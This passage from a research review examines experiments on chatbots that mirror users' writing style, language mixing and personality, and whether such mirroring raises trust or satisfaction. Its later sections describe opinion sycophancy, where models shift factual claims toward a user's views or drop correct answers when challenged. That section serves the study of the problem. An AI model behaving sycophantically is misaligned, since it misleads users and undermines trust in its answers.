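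Faults in the agent may also have hidden an effect. It answered every fragment of speech it detected, and in 11 of the 30 conversations the agent and the user talked over each other. Hoegen and colleagues warn that matching could make such problems worse. If a poor answer annoys a user, the user will sound annoyed, and the agent will copy that tone.

Apple researchers reported a positive result in *Mirroring to Build Trust in Digital Assistants* (Metcalf, Theobald and colleagues, 2019). Twenty people made spoken requests to an assistant that a hidden operator controlled. They first used a chatty version and a terse version, with half starting on each. They then used a mirroring version, for which the operator scored each request from 1 to 5 for chattiness and chose a reply at the same level. A terse person who asked about the weather might hear "74 and clear", while a talkative one might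 hear a long sentence with advice about jackets. The average rating of the assistant's likeability and trustworthiness rose from 4.0 before the study to 4.46 afterwards on a seven-point scale (p ≤ .01).

That increase is weak evidence for mirroring. Everyone used the mirroring version last, and nobody had a third session without mirroring. In the survey beforehand, participants answered questions about their daily use of Siri, Apple's commercial assistant, so the comparison is partly between Siri and an assistant whose answers were chosen by a person. The tasks also changed, from short written prompts in the chatty and terse sessions to a picture story about an evening out in the mirroring session. The sign-up form had a field for an Apple email address, so the participants were probably employees, and 17 of the 20 were men.

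It is also unclear how much the ratings reflect trust. The printed survey has items on disliking Siri, feeling close to it and finding it exciting, but none on honesty or reliability. Another item, on whether Siri "uses the kind of words that I do", would have shown whether people noticed the mirroring, but Metcalf and colleagues don't report its result separately.

Most participants preferred an assistant whose style matched their own, but some did not. Fourteen preferred the chatty version, while only 12 described themselves as chatty, so at least two people with a terse style preferred a chatty assistant. Preferences also depended on the task.

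### Matching a user's mix of languages

Many bilingual people mix their languages in one conversation or even one sentence, which linguists call code-switching or code-mixing. Researchers can use chatbots that do the same to test the effects of style matching. Users will probably notice this kind of matching, whereas they may not notice whether a chatbot uses "a" and "the" as often as they do.

Bawa, Khadpe and colleagues (2020), in *Do Multilingual Users Prefer Chat-bots that Code-mix?*, studied 91 people from India who spoke English and at least basic Hindi. Trained linguists, unseen by the users, rewrote replies from an English chatbot called Mitsuku to include a prescribed amount of Hindi. Everyone first talked to an English-only version. Then 46 people used a version that mixed the languages in every reply, whatever the user did. The other 45 used a version that began in English, added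 a little Hindi, and continued mixing the languages only if the user mixed them too.

On seven-point scales, people rated the chatbots that mixed Hindi and English higher than the English-only one for conversational ability (5.28 against 4.46) and for resemblance to a human (5.24 against 4.39). Participants always used the English-only version first, so practice or novelty may explain some of the difference. The researchers chose this order because meeting a Hindi-speaking chatbot first would change how people judged an English one.

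The comparison between the two mixing chatbots is a better test of matching, because only one of them responded to the user's own choices. Among the 64 people who mixed languages themselves, the responsive version had no advantage, scoring 5.38 for human-likeness against 5.5 for the one that always mixed. Bawa and colleagues see weak support for adaptation in the responsive version's slightly more uniform ratings, with a standard deviation of 1.07 against 1.20. But the difference is small, and the comparison leaves out everyone who kept to English, the people a responsive chatbot should suit best. People who thought the chatbot had reciprocated their language choices were also more likely to call its mixing natural. This doesn't show that reciprocation made the mixing feel natural, because someone who enjoyed the conversation may have answered both questions generously.

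Geckt, Fricke and Wintner (2025), in *Strategies of Code-switching in Human-Machine Dialogs*, used GPT-4 in place of the linguists. They had Spanish-English bilinguals in the United States play a map game with the model, in which one player describes a route and the other draws it. They recruited 50 people for each version of the chatbot. In the first experiment, software translated whole replies into the other language according to different rules, some of which responded to the user's language. In the second, it inserted English nouns into Spanish sentences, sometimes in combinations that bilingual speakers do not use, such as "la fork", which has a feminine article although the Spanish word for fork is masculine.

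Participants generally enjoyed the game when the language switching was predictable, but enjoyed it less and did worse when the switching was random or ungrammatical. A chatbot that mixes languages to match its users can therefore still annoy them if it mixes badly. Geckt and colleagues also describe a 2020 study by Parekh and colleagues in which people switched languages significantly more when the chatbot did.

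Users may also choose their language to suit the machine. *Beyond Bilingual* (Bush, Minnaar and colleagues, 2026) cites a study by Choi and colleagues in which multilingual people avoided languages they did not expect a conversational agent to handle. A chatbot that matches such a user's English may be copying a choice the user made to accommodate it. In Bush and colleagues' own experiment, 42 students in Curaçao and Aruba, where most people use four languages, held two conversations with a chatbot. English dominated both, though Spanish and the local creole rose from 15% of messages in the conversation about university to 24% in the one about food and culture. Bush and colleagues had predicted that students would feel less comfortable switching languages with a chatbot than with a person, but found no sign of this.

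### An adaptive chatbot that users liked less

The most informative experiment on written style used a modern language model and a larger sample. In *The Adaptation Paradox*, Brandt and Wang (2025) randomly assigned 162 American adults to versions of a companion chatbot that ran on GPT-4.1-nano, a small OpenAI model. Participants chatted with it for ten minutes about whatever they liked. Before collecting data, the researchers publicly registered their prediction that an adaptive style would improve people's ratings.

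In the static version, the model had the same instruction throughout, to be "helpful, friendly, and moderately formal". In the adaptive version, before every reply, a program counted the function words in the user's last five messages, used the counts to describe the user's style, and wrote a new instruction for the model. For an informal, sociable user, it might instruct the model to be casual and friendly. Users did not know which version they had.

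The experiment also varied whether the chatbot had no avatar, one the user picked from a gallery, or one the user designed. People who designed an avatar reported more rapport than those who picked one (3.96 versus 3.53 out of 5), though neither group differed reliably from people with no avatar. The effect of linguistic style did not depend significantly on the avatar for any outcome, so the static and adaptive groups can be compared without separating them by avatar.

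| Rating | F(1, 156) for style | p | Share of variance (ω²) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction | 7.00 | .009 | .035 |
| Human-likeness | 5.39 | .022 | .027 |
| Personalisation | 4.06 | .046 | .019 |
| Trust | 3.70 | .056 | .016 |
| Engagement | 3.28 | .072 | .013 |
| Rapport | 2.86 | .093 | .011 |
| Social presence | 2.09 | .151 | .006 |

The adaptive chatbot scored lower than the static version on satisfaction (by a reported 0.35 standard deviations), human-likeness and personalisation. Trust did not differ significantly, but the F value corresponds to a gap of about 0.3 standard deviations. That gap probably also favoured the static version, since every significant difference did. This result is therefore better read as a possible loss of trust than as evidence of no effect.

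When asked whether the chatbot's language seemed to adapt to their own, people rated the static version higher than the adaptive one (4.14 versus 3.74 out of 5, p = .003). Brandt and Wang call this the adaptation paradox.

The evidence that the adaptive style lowered satisfaction is weaker than its p-value of .009 suggests. Brandt and Wang tested seven outcomes, so there is a fair chance that at least one would fall below .05 by luck. They corrected for this when they explored the topics of the conversations, but not for the seven main outcomes. The same correction would raise the p-value for satisfaction to about .063 and leave none of the seven below .05. Even so, nothing in the table suggests that the adaptive style helped.

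### Whether the adaptive chatbot really matched more closely

The paradox depends on the adaptive chatbot having matched its users better, which it did only in a limited sense. Its average Language Style Matching score was not significantly different from the static chatbot's, but its score held steadier as the conversation went on, while the static chatbot's fell. The slopes differed by 0.006 a turn, or 0.06 over ten turns on a scale from 0 to 1.

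If the two chatbots matched their users about equally on average but the slopes differed, the static chatbot probably matched its users more closely at the start and less closely at the end. Users who formed an impression in the first few exchanges could reasonably have judged it the more adaptive chatbot. That would resolve the paradox, because users would have been right about the part of the conversation that shaped their opinion.

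The averages may have been so close because the program measured function words but told the model to adopt a tone. A model can sound casual without using prepositions at the user's rate. The static chatbot also saw the user's messages and could pick up their style without being told to. The experiment therefore compared a fixed instruction about tone with one that a program rewrote before every reply. Because the overall level of matching was about the same in both cases, the experiment cannot show what happens when a chatbot matches its users more closely.

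The adaptiveness rating is also hard to interpret. People may have given the chatbot with fixed instructions a 4.14 because they noticed that it matched their style without being told to. They might equally have given a high score to any chatbot whose replies addressed what they had said. Without a chatbot that clearly failed to match for comparison, there is no way to tell whether the question measures style at all.

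### Incoherence and overaccommodation

Brandt and Wang attribute their result to a loss of coherence. They argue that people expect a conversational partner to have a stable character and are disappointed by an agent whose manner keeps shifting. Because the adaptation was hidden, users could not see a reason for the shifts and may have experienced them as random, whereas visible adaptation might have seemed attentive. This would explain why the adaptive chatbot seemed both less personal and less adaptive. The map-game results of Geckt and colleagues fit this explanation, since bilingual users disliked switching they could not predict.

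Brandt and Wang acknowledge that the explanation remains a conjecture. They do not report how much the chatbot's style varied from one reply to the next. The program used the last five messages each time, so a new message would change only part of its input, and successive instructions may often have been similar. The questionnaire asked people whether the chatbot had kept a consistent style. Their answers would be the most direct evidence on the coherence account, but the article does not report them.

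Brandt and Wang also suggest that their result could be a form of overaccommodation. In communication accommodation theory, this means converging further than the other person needs or wants, so that they react badly. High matching scores alone can't establish overaccommodation, because they don't show whether the adjustment was unwelcome. Blevins calls ChatGPT's behaviour overaccommodating because it follows users more than they follow it, but did not ask users what they thought.

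Overaccommodation explains the experiment's results less well than incoherence does. If the adaptive chatbot had gone too far, it should have matched its users more closely on average, and they should have found it too adaptive, but neither happened. It could still have gone too far in tone, such as by answering a relaxed message with exaggerated slang, which a count of function words would miss.

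Testing two more versions of the chatbot would help show whether the problem is its changing style or how closely it matches the user. The first would copy the user's style after a few messages and keep that style until the end. The second would change its style before every reply but follow instructions written for a different user, so it wouldn't match. If the changing style is the problem, users should like the first version and dislike the second. If close matching is the problem, they should dislike the first and tolerate the second.

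Brandt and Wang propose related experiments that would smooth out changes in style or make the adaptation visible. *Navigating the Synchrony-Stability Frontier in Adaptive Chatbots* (2025) uses simulations with language models to study the trade-off between matching the user's style and keeping a stable persona. Simulations can show how much a given amount of matching reduces stability, but researchers need human participants to find out how much people mind.

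### Warmth and suitability as rival explanations

Matching a user's style often changes how friendly a chatbot sounds. A chatbot that copies a cheerful user sounds cheerful, and people may enjoy the cheerfulness whether or not it resembles their own style. An experiment on fixed styles shows how large such an effect can be.

In *Mind the Style*, Derner, Kučera and colleagues (2026) gave people a map and eight minutes to find an embassy. A chatbot based on GPT-4.1 helped 312 of them. Of these, 155 used a friendly version that encouraged them, and 157 used a direct version that gave only brief instructions. Both versions described the same route, and neither adapted to the user. On a satisfaction questionnaire scored from 19 to 133, the friendly version averaged 101.87 and the direct one 95.86, a difference of 0.36 standard deviations. People also found the embassy more often with the friendly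 version (76% against 62%).

Whether people found the embassy did not significantly predict how satisfied they were, so it did not explain the difference in satisfaction. People did not rate the friendly version significantly higher for naturalness or for help with the task, and the researchers did not measure trust. Tone may not be the only reason for the friendly version's higher success rate, since that version also repeated directions when people seemed confused and sometimes mentioned nearby landmarks. Another 158 people who followed written directions without a chatbot did best of all.

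A difference in warmth alone can therefore raise satisfaction by about a third of a standard deviation, an effect as large as most that researchers expect from matching. The style-matching studies do not rule out such an effect. In the Apple study, talkative people got talkative replies, which most participants preferred anyway. Some of Bawa and colleagues' participants said they liked the mixed-language chatbot because it seemed friendlier.

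Differences in warmth could also have lowered satisfaction with the adaptive chatbot in Brandt and Wang's experiment. They told the static chatbot to be friendly with everyone, but the adaptive chatbot's tone depended on the user, so a reserved person may have received cooler replies. This would have affected only some users, so it probably doesn't explain the whole loss of satisfaction. Ratings of the chatbot's friendliness would have helped test this explanation.

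People may also like a chatbot's style because it suits the chatbot's role. In *Chatbots language design*, Chaves, Egbert and colleagues (2021) showed people pairs of tourist assistant answers that gave similar information in different registers, or language suited to different situations. Participants chose which answer they found more appropriate, more credible and a better experience. Features of the language predicted these choices better than differences between the participants did. If people mainly wanted a chatbot to sound like them, their preferences should have varied more from person to person. However, participants read the answers without talking to the chatbot themselves, so they may have had little reason to care whether it resembled them.

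Researchers could fix both problems by giving each person in the control group a chatbot matched to someone else in the study. The two groups would then receive the same overall mix of warm and cool, formal and casual replies, and would differ only in whether the replies matched the reader's own style. None of the experiments described here used such a control.

### The evidence taken together

| Study | People | Comparison | Result |
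|---|---|---|---|
| Hoegen and colleagues | 30 | Voice agent with and without matching | Trust p = .22, interaction p = .84; higher trust in one small subgroup |
| Metcalf and colleagues | 20 | Mirroring assistant against earlier use of Siri | Rating rose from 4.0 to 4.46 out of 7; no control group |
| Bawa and colleagues | 91 | Responsive mixing of languages against constant mixing | Human-likeness 5.38 against 5.5 out of 7 among 64 users who mixed |
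| Geckt and colleagues | 50 recruited per version | Predictable switching against random or ungrammatical switching | More enjoyment and success with predictable switching |
| Brandt and Wang | 162 | Adaptive style against static style | Satisfaction lower with adaptation (p = .009), trust p = .056 |
| Derner and colleagues | 312 with a chatbot | Friendly style against direct style, no matching | Satisfaction 0.36 standard deviations higher with the friendly style |

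There is little evidence for the third premise, that mirroring raises trust and satisfaction, when it comes to mirroring a user's style. Only the study with the weakest design showed an overall gain, and the largest randomised experiment points the other way. Neither that experiment nor the comparison between responsive and constant language mixing suggests that making a current chatbot adapt its style would bring large benefits.

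Small benefits remain possible. Derner and colleagues calculated that detecting an effect of 0.3 standard deviations takes about 170 to 180 people in each group, but Brandt and Wang had about 81 for each style, and Hoegen and colleagues had 15. All the conversations were also short, so the experiments could not detect trust that builds up over weeks of use. They measured trust with questionnaires. Hoegen, Metcalf, and Brandt and Wang did not record whether people relied more on a matching chatbot's advice. Separate experiments, some of them set in debates, have tested persuasion.

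The second premise, that users notice mirroring, is plausible for conspicuous features such as a change of language. Bawa and colleagues' participants could say whether they thought the chatbot had reciprocated their choices. For subtler features, the only direct evidence is Brandt and Wang's question about adaptiveness, and the answers did not follow the manipulation. But the two chatbots matched their users about equally on average, so the answers do not show whether people notice matching. To test this, an experiment would have to produce a clear difference in matching and then ask people how similar the chatbot's language was to their own.

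## Chatbots that take on the user's personality

Personality is a set of tendencies that stay fairly constant over time and across situations. In conversation, an outgoing person tends to raise new topics, ask questions and sound enthusiastic. A chatbot that shares this personality will do the same throughout the conversation, even if its user sends a curt reply while in a hurry, whereas a chatbot that matches style would turn curt as well. If users dislike a chatbot whose manner keeps shifting, as Brandt and Wang suspected, personality matching should suit them better because the chatbot can keep the same manner.

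### How a chatbot gets its personality

Most researchers describe personality with the Big Five traits: openness (curiosity and creativity), conscientiousness (organisation and diligence), extraversion, agreeableness (cooperation and warmth) and neuroticism (a tendency to anxiety, the opposite of emotional stability). They score people on each trait by asking them to rate how well statements describe them.

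Researchers usually give a model a personality by turning a questionnaire into instructions. For *Affiliation in human-AI interactions is based on shared psychological traits*, Castiello, Pitliya and colleagues (2026) wrote a GPT-4 prompt that included answers to a twenty-item anxiety inventory, such as "I almost always feel nervous and restless". For a second chatbot, they used the answers a calm person would give. They told both chatbots to write as if chatting with a friend and to keep each reply to two or three sentences.

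In *Vibe Check*, Rahman and Desai (2025) developed a more systematic method. For each of the five traits, they wrote descriptions of a low, medium and high level, and added directions on tone, word choice and punctuation. They had GPT-4o fill in personality questionnaires under all 243 possible combinations of levels. The scores fell in the intended range for 92.3% of the trait settings, and every miss involved a medium level.

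Using a questionnaire to check a chatbot's prompted personality is partly circular, because the model answers questions about qualities that its prompt has just described. Eder, Lechner and Jakesch (2025), in *Effects of Personality- and Opinion-Alignment in Human-AI Interaction*, took keywords for their prompts from the same questionnaire they later used as a check. Their extraverted version of GPT-5 scored the maximum of 5.00 on extraversion, and their introverted version scored 1.27.

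Conversations provide better evidence. Eder and colleagues had GPT-5 read 50 simulated conversations, and it identified the intended personality in 47. Castiello and colleagues found that the anxious GPT-4 favoured the words "worry" and "nervous", while the calm one favoured "absolutely" and "awesome". The prompts clearly changed the text, but it is less clear that users perceived the change as a personality. Eder and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot be sure their participants did.

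### Drift in long conversations

The first premise, that models mirror their users, requires chatbots to take on a user's personality without being told to. They may be able to infer that personality. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025) cites research by Peters and Matz in which models inferred people's traits from conversations of 15 turns. But the average user in WildChat, the collection of real ChatGPT conversations, exchanged only 2.5 turns, which gives a model little evidence of personality. The same article says it is an open question how and when mirroring emerges in long, natural conversations.

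Much of the research on drift pairs one model with another. In an early study, Frisch and Giulianelli (2024) gave GPT-3.5 agents different personality profiles and had them interact. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) reports that some profiles were more consistent than others, and that the agents also varied by profile in how closely their language matched their partner's. Also in 2024, Li and colleagues found that a Llama 2 model drifted significantly from its assigned persona within eight rounds of talking to a copy of itself. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) reviews one explanation, that the original instructions carry less weight as the conversation grows.

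*Echoing* (Shekkizhar, Cosentino and colleagues, 2025) provides the clearest evidence that models drift towards a partner. The study ran more than 2,500 conversations between agents, models that act on someone's behalf, and gave each agent its own role and objective. Agents abandoned their role and mirrored their partner in up to 70% of cases, depending on the model and the subject, and tended to do so after seven or more turns. Advanced reasoning models still did it 32.8% of the time, though having agents reply in a structured format at certain points cut the rate to 9%. The agents copied a role, which is different from copying a set of traits. Shekkizhar and colleagues also argue that human users steady a conversation in a way that other agents don't.

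With simulated users, models that lose an assigned persona seem to return to their default manner. In *The Governance of Human-LLM Interaction*, Reani, Zhang and Tian (2026) gave three models the same 100 scripts, each with 100 user messages. Each model answered in its default manner, as a sarcastic persona, and as a cold persona that avoided empathy. Another model scored all 90,000 replies on seven-point scales. By the late part of the conversations, the gap between the sarcastic persona and the default had shrunk from 2.84 points to 1.12 for GPT-4o mini and from 2.78 to 1.16 for DeepSeek-V3, but only from 3.80 to 3.65 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. The cold persona grew warmer in all three models but kept more than 70% of its original distance from the default.

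A model wrote the users' messages in advance, so the scripted users could not react to a rude reply. Reani and colleagues also did not compare the replies with the users' own manner. If the users were polite, some of the apparent drift towards a polite default could have been drift towards the users' manner.

Models without an assigned persona can drift too. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) tracked models' internal activity while they talked to simulated users. This activity moved furthest from the pattern typical of a helpful assistant in conversations about therapy and philosophy. Mirroring could be part of the reason, since people reveal a lot about themselves in therapy, but the paper measured only how far the models moved from their default, not whether they moved towards the user.

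A direct test would start with users whose trait scores are known. Judges would rate the chatbot's traits early and late in each conversation, and researchers would check whether the ratings moved closer to its own user's scores than to other users' scores. In their first two experiments, Castiello and colleagues limited GPT-4 to its prompt, two sample replies and the last eight turns, partly to stop it drifting towards the participant's language.

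### Three experiments on shared traits

Research on simpler software had produced mixed results. Castiello and colleagues cite a 1996 study by Moon and Nass in which people felt more attracted to a computer whose dominant or submissive language matched their own personality. But Rahman and Desai describe an experiment by Isbister and Nass in which people tended to favour a character whose personality complemented theirs.

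Castiello and colleagues recruited 100 people for each of three experiments. Participants knew they were talking to an AI and chatted with two versions of it in random order. They rated six statements about each version on a scale from −2 to 2. Four statements were that they and the chatbot were similar, that they enjoyed the conversation, that they would chat again and that they felt understood. The other two, that the chatbot was different from them and that they felt distant from it, counted in reverse. The affiliation score is the average of the six ratings.

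The first experiment compared the anxious and calm versions of GPT-4, with 89 people in the final analysis. Overall, people felt more affiliation with the calm version, by 0.62 standard deviations. It averaged 0.61, against presumably −0.20 for the anxious version (the article prints −20, which is outside the scale). But the more anxious people were, the less they favoured the calm version (d = 0.57, p = .009). The article reports a correlation of .22 for this result, but the effect size and p-value both fit a correlation of about .27.

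In the second experiment, 97 people talked to an extraverted and an introverted version of the chatbot. The two versions' average ratings did not differ reliably (0.55 and 0.36, p = .157), but people who were more extraverted favoured the extraverted version more strongly (d = 0.44, p = .035).

If people prefer a chatbot like themselves, anxious people should rate the anxious version higher than other people do and the calm version lower. Extraverts should likewise rate the extraverted version higher and the introverted version lower. Only two of these four predictions held.

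| Chatbot | User's trait | Correlation expected from similarity | Correlation with affiliation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anxious | Anxiety | Positive | .30 (p = .004) |
| Calm | Anxiety | Negative | −.10 (p = .341) |
| Extraverted | Extraversion | Positive | .28 (p = .006) |
| Introverted | Extraversion | Negative | .02 (p = .834) |

So introverts did not rate the introverted chatbot higher than extraverts did. Castiello and colleagues suggest that calm and introversion are hard to convey in a short text chat, and Rahman and Desai report that earlier designers had the same difficulty with introverted chatbots. The first correlation means that anxious people rated the anxious chatbot higher than less anxious people did, but it doesn't establish that they preferred it to the calm one.

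The preregistered third experiment matched the chatbot to each person. One hundred people completed a 44-item Big Five questionnaire, scored so that each trait ran from −2 to 2. One version of GPT-4.1 received the person's profile, and the other received the same profile with every sign reversed. Someone with 2 for openness and −1 for agreeableness would get one chatbot with those scores and another with −2 and 1.

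After 24 turns with each chatbot, people felt 0.57 standard deviations more affiliation with the one that matched their personality than with the opposite one (95% confidence interval 0.36 to 0.78). The difference was larger for people with more extreme profiles, whose two chatbots were less alike. While 64% of people scored the matching chatbot higher, the rest preferred the opposite one or scored the two equally.

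### Similarity or appealing traits

A chatbot with its user's profile will usually have an attractive personality, because most people describe themselves favourably. Rahman and Desai's participants gave themselves an average of 4.08 out of 5 for openness, 4.02 for agreeableness and 3.73 for conscientiousness. Reversing such a profile produces a chatbot that is incurious, quarrelsome and careless. In Castiello and colleagues' third experiment, the matching chatbots sent far more positive messages (d = 1.00) and fewer negative messages (d = 0.74) than the opposite chatbots. People may have preferred the matching chatbots because they were more pleasant, rather than because they were similar to their users.

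The appeal of certain traits could also explain many of the cases in which people did not prefer the chatbot that matched them. For a disagreeable person, the opposite chatbot is the agreeable one. If everybody likes agreeable chatbots, the preference for a match should increase with the user's own agreeableness, and an exploratory analysis found that it did. Extraversion showed the same pattern, but it was significant only after the researchers dropped two other traits from the analysis. Castiello and colleagues suggest instead that people who favoured the opposite may have been responding to the artificial nature of the conversation. Some of these preferences were probably due to chance, since people had only one conversation with each version and one may have gone better.

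But the appeal of the traits themselves can't explain all the results. If it did, neurotic users should have shown less preference for their matching chatbot, because it sounds anxious. The trend was in the opposite direction, though it was not significant. The first experiment is stronger evidence that similarity matters. The anxious chatbot was unpopular overall but less so among anxious people, which would not happen if everyone preferred pleasant traits to the same degree.

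Castiello and colleagues also point out that people wrote more positively to the chatbot that matched them, and treat this as an implicit sign of affiliation. This is weak support, because in the first experiment people wrote more positively to the calm chatbot however anxious they were, so they may just have been responding to its cheerful tone.

People can feel that a chatbot is similar to them even when it isn't. Kadambi, D'Elia and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model Interactions*, collected more than 2,000 interactions between 115 people, mostly young adults, and chatbots based on Gemini 2.0. For 58 participants, they set the chatbot's warmth and competence to a minimal, medium or maximal level, and each person tried all nine combinations. For the other 57, they did the same with cognitive empathy (appearing to understand the user's state of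 mind) and affective empathy (appearing to share the user's feelings).

None of the chatbots was matched to the user. Yet on a seven-point scale, people rated the warmest chatbot 1.03 points more similar to themselves than the least warm one, and the most competent 0.77 points more similar than the least competent. Nearly all of the increase came between the minimal and medium levels. People apparently see more of themselves in a chatbot they find appealing. Two of the six statements in Castiello and colleagues' affiliation score are about similarity or difference, so a pleasant chatbot could have scored well on those too.

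As with style, a control group whose chatbots were matched to other participants would separate the two explanations.

### Trust and felt connection

None of the six statements in the affiliation score mentions trust. In a blog post about the research, *People Affiliate more with AI that Resemble to Themselves*, the team suggests that mirroring a person's psychology could increase trust, perhaps even in healthcare. (OneReach.ai, the company whose chatbot platform they used, helped to fund the work.)

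However, Kadambi and colleagues found that connection and trust can depend on different things. Raising the chatbot's competence from minimal to maximal increased trust by 2.31 points, while the same change in warmth increased it by 0.60. When the chatbot appeared to share people's feelings, they felt closer and more similar to it but did not trust it more. In the group where warmth and competence varied, people also felt more similar to the chatbot when they discussed relationships or lifestyle than when they discussed biology or history (3.07 against 2.25), but trust again did not change. The effect of competence was very large partly because the researchers had told the weakest version to show minimal competence.

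Rahman and Desai measured both trust and personality match. Their 150 participants planned a day in New York with a chatbot that showed all five traits at a low, medium or high level. The formula for the match was

match = 1 − *d* / √80.

The distance *d* is the square root of the sum of the squared differences between the user's and the chatbot's scores on the five traits. Its largest possible value is √80, so the match runs from 0 to 1. For example, a user might score 4 on openness, conscientiousness and agreeableness and 3 on extraversion and emotional stability. The medium chatbot counts as 3 on every trait, so it differs from this user by one point on three traits, which gives a *d* of √3 and a match of 0.81. The user's match is 0.63 with the high chatbot, which counts as 5 on every trait, and 0.34 with the low one, which counts as 1.

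The match correlated with trust at .288. But as the example suggests, people tend to resemble the medium chatbot most, and they also trusted it most, with an average rating of 5.79 out of 7, compared with 5.52 for the high version and 5.30 for the low. After Rahman and Desai allowed for which chatbot people had used, the match explained only another 2.5% of the variation in trust, a borderline result (p = .049 on one test and .084 on another). The match did not significantly improve predictions of how likeable, enjoyable or intelligent people found the chatbot.

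The best personality may also depend on the task. In *Role of Personality in Conversational Information Seeking*, Abukar, Zhai and Fu (2026) expected people to do better with an assistant whose extraversion and conscientiousness matched their own. They had 26 people, mostly students, use an extraverted, a conscientious and a neutral assistant to plan a trip, choose a phone and check a claim about a detox diet. Their strongest finding was that people's trust in each assistant and willingness to delegate to it depended on the task. With so few participants, the experiment could easily have missed an effect of matching.

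Personality pairings can affect what people produce without noticeably changing how they feel about the collaboration. In *Personality pairing improves human-AI collaboration*, Ju and Aral (2025) randomly assigned traits to AI agents and had 1,258 people spend 40 minutes making advertisements with them. Independent raters preferred the text when extraverts worked with extraverted agents and when conscientious people worked with conscientious ones. People high in openness also produced better text with conscientious agents, so matching traits were not the only pairings that helped. None of the pairings reliably changed how participants rated the teamwork, including communication, mutual support and cohesion, once Ju and Aral corrected for the number of combinations they tested. They did not measure trust directly.

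The largest direct test of trust gives the least support to personality matching. Eder and colleagues randomly assigned 1,000 people in the UK to discuss a topic such as space exploration with an extraverted or introverted version of GPT-5 for up to five minutes. They had preregistered the prediction that people would trust a chatbot more if its personality was similar to their own. Average trust was almost the same for the two versions (3.42 and 3.37 out of 5), and introverts trusted the extraverted chatbot as much as extraverts did. But introverts trusted the introverted chatbot less than extraverts did (r = .19, p = .004), which is the opposite of what the researchers predicted.

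Eder and colleagues suggest that introverts may have struggled to keep a conversation going with a chatbot that took little initiative. Another possibility is that extraverts trust chatbots more in general, as De Duro, Veltri and Golino (2025) found in *Measuring and identifying factors of individuals' trust in Large Language Models*, a survey of 1,000 Americans. But this alone would have raised extraverts' trust in both versions. In this experiment, people's trust depended much more on whether the chatbot agreed with them about the topic than on personality.

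## Agreement with the user's opinions and how it differs from style

Agreement is harder to study than style because a chatbot may agree with a user for good reasons, and because it can support the user's opinion through tone or word choice without stating it outright.

### A test that separates the two

To tell agreement from style matching, researchers can vary one feature of the user's message at a time. They first change only the opinion, for example from "remote work makes people lazy" to "remote work makes people productive". Then they change only the wording, for example by rewriting slang in standard English. For each version, they record the reply's style (its length, formality and warmth) and its claims, including how firmly they are stated. They need many replies to each version because a model can answer the same message differently each time.

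| What changes in the message | What changes in the reply | Example | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wording | Form | A user who writes slang reads "depends on the job tbh", and one who writes formally reads "It depends on the job." | Style matching |
| Opinion | Claims | A critic of remote work reads that it lowers output, and a supporter reads that it raises output. | Opinion sycophancy, if neither message contains evidence |
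| Opinion | Form | Both read that the evidence is mixed, but the critic gets a more apologetic reply. | Tact |
| Wording | Claims | The same question gets "yes" in one dialect and "no" in another. | A reaction to who the user seems to be, or to the kind of text |

A chatbot's answers can depend on both the user's opinion and the user's writing style. Suppose users ask a chatbot whether remote work lowers output. It says yes in 60% of its replies to critics of remote work who write casually and 50% of its replies to critics who write formally. For supporters, the figures are 20% and 10%. Changing the user's opinion then shifts the rate of "yes" answers by 40 percentage points in either style, and changing the style shifts it by 10 points for either opinion. Adding prompts that state no opinion would show whether the chatbot shifts its answers toward critics, supporters or both.

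### Hard cases

A warm reply can still disagree, as the outgoing chatbot's reply about the new job did. If that chatbot would tell a supporter of remote work the same thing, the user's opinion has not affected its claim. However, politeness can weaken a claim without reversing it. In *Pander Score*, Botas, de Font-Reaulx and Hewitt (2026) imagine an employee who is nearly certain that a deal will fail but tells a confident boss that there is still hope. The employee has moved towards the boss's view without endorsing it. Researchers therefore need to record how strongly a reply supports a claim as well as which side it takes.

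A curt reply can be sycophantic. For example, a chatbot might disagree that remote workers are lazy, then answer, "Fine. They're lazy," when the user insists. The chatbot has changed its position without being given a reason, but a measure of flattery would not detect this because the reply isn't warm.

Loaded words are harder to classify as style or opinion. Suppose a manager asks, "How do I get the slackers who work from home to do something?" A chatbot that repeats "slackers" has matched the manager's vocabulary, which would count as convergence under Blevins's noun score. If it then recommends software to monitor the staff, it has also accepted the manager's assumption that they are idle. To check, one can replace "slackers" with "staff" in the reply. If the advice still makes sense only for people who aren't working, the chatbot has adopted the opinion as well as the word.

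The way a person writes can also change what a model claims. In *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk*, Kearney, Binns and Gal (2025) added a factual question to the end of each of 8,011 conversations between 1,396 people and various chatbots. Some questions concerned politically charged subjects, such as climate change. The two open models they tested were more likely to shift their answers in a conservative direction for older people and a liberal direction for younger ones. *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?* (2025) also found that ChatGPT fitted its answers to users' political views when the researchers had only implied those views.

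Whether this counts as opinion sycophancy depends on how the model arrives at its answer. It may infer the user's politics and move its stance towards them, which would be sycophancy based on a guess. Alternatively, the user's language may resemble texts in which certain answers are common, and the model may reproduce those answers. Kearney and colleagues cannot distinguish these explanations, and their conversations showed the models what people talked about as well as how they wrote. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) has a more suitable design, with some prompts that signal a user's identity through dialect and others that state it outright. If both have the same effect on an answer, the model is probably reacting to who it takes the user to be.

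A model should change its answer when a user supplies real evidence. For example, the manager might paste in records showing that output fell after the team went remote. Researchers can check whether the records or the manager's opinion changed the answer by having a user who supports remote work supply the same records. If the model is responding to the evidence, both replies should shift in the same direction, whereas a deferential model would shift each reply toward that user's opinion.

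A model may change its answer only because the user disagreed, even when the new answer is correct, so checking for correctness isn't enough. *Evaluating Sycophancy in Chinese Large Language Models on Factual Questions* (2026) describes "progressive" sycophancy, in which following the user corrects a wrong answer, and "regressive" sycophancy, in which it replaces a right answer with a wrong one.

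### How much models agree

Research on sycophancy began with models that are now several generations old. According to *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models* (Batzner, Stocker and colleagues, 2025), Perez and colleagues introduced the concept in 2022. They gave models short biographies of imaginary users, such as a PhD candidate at MIT, to see whether the answers changed with the user. In 2023, Sharma and colleagues asked models "Are you sure?" and found that the models often abandoned correct answers. Batzner and colleagues warn that tests with biographies may confuse sycophancy with legitimate personalisation, and note that none of the studies they reviewed measured whether people perceive the replies as sycophantic.

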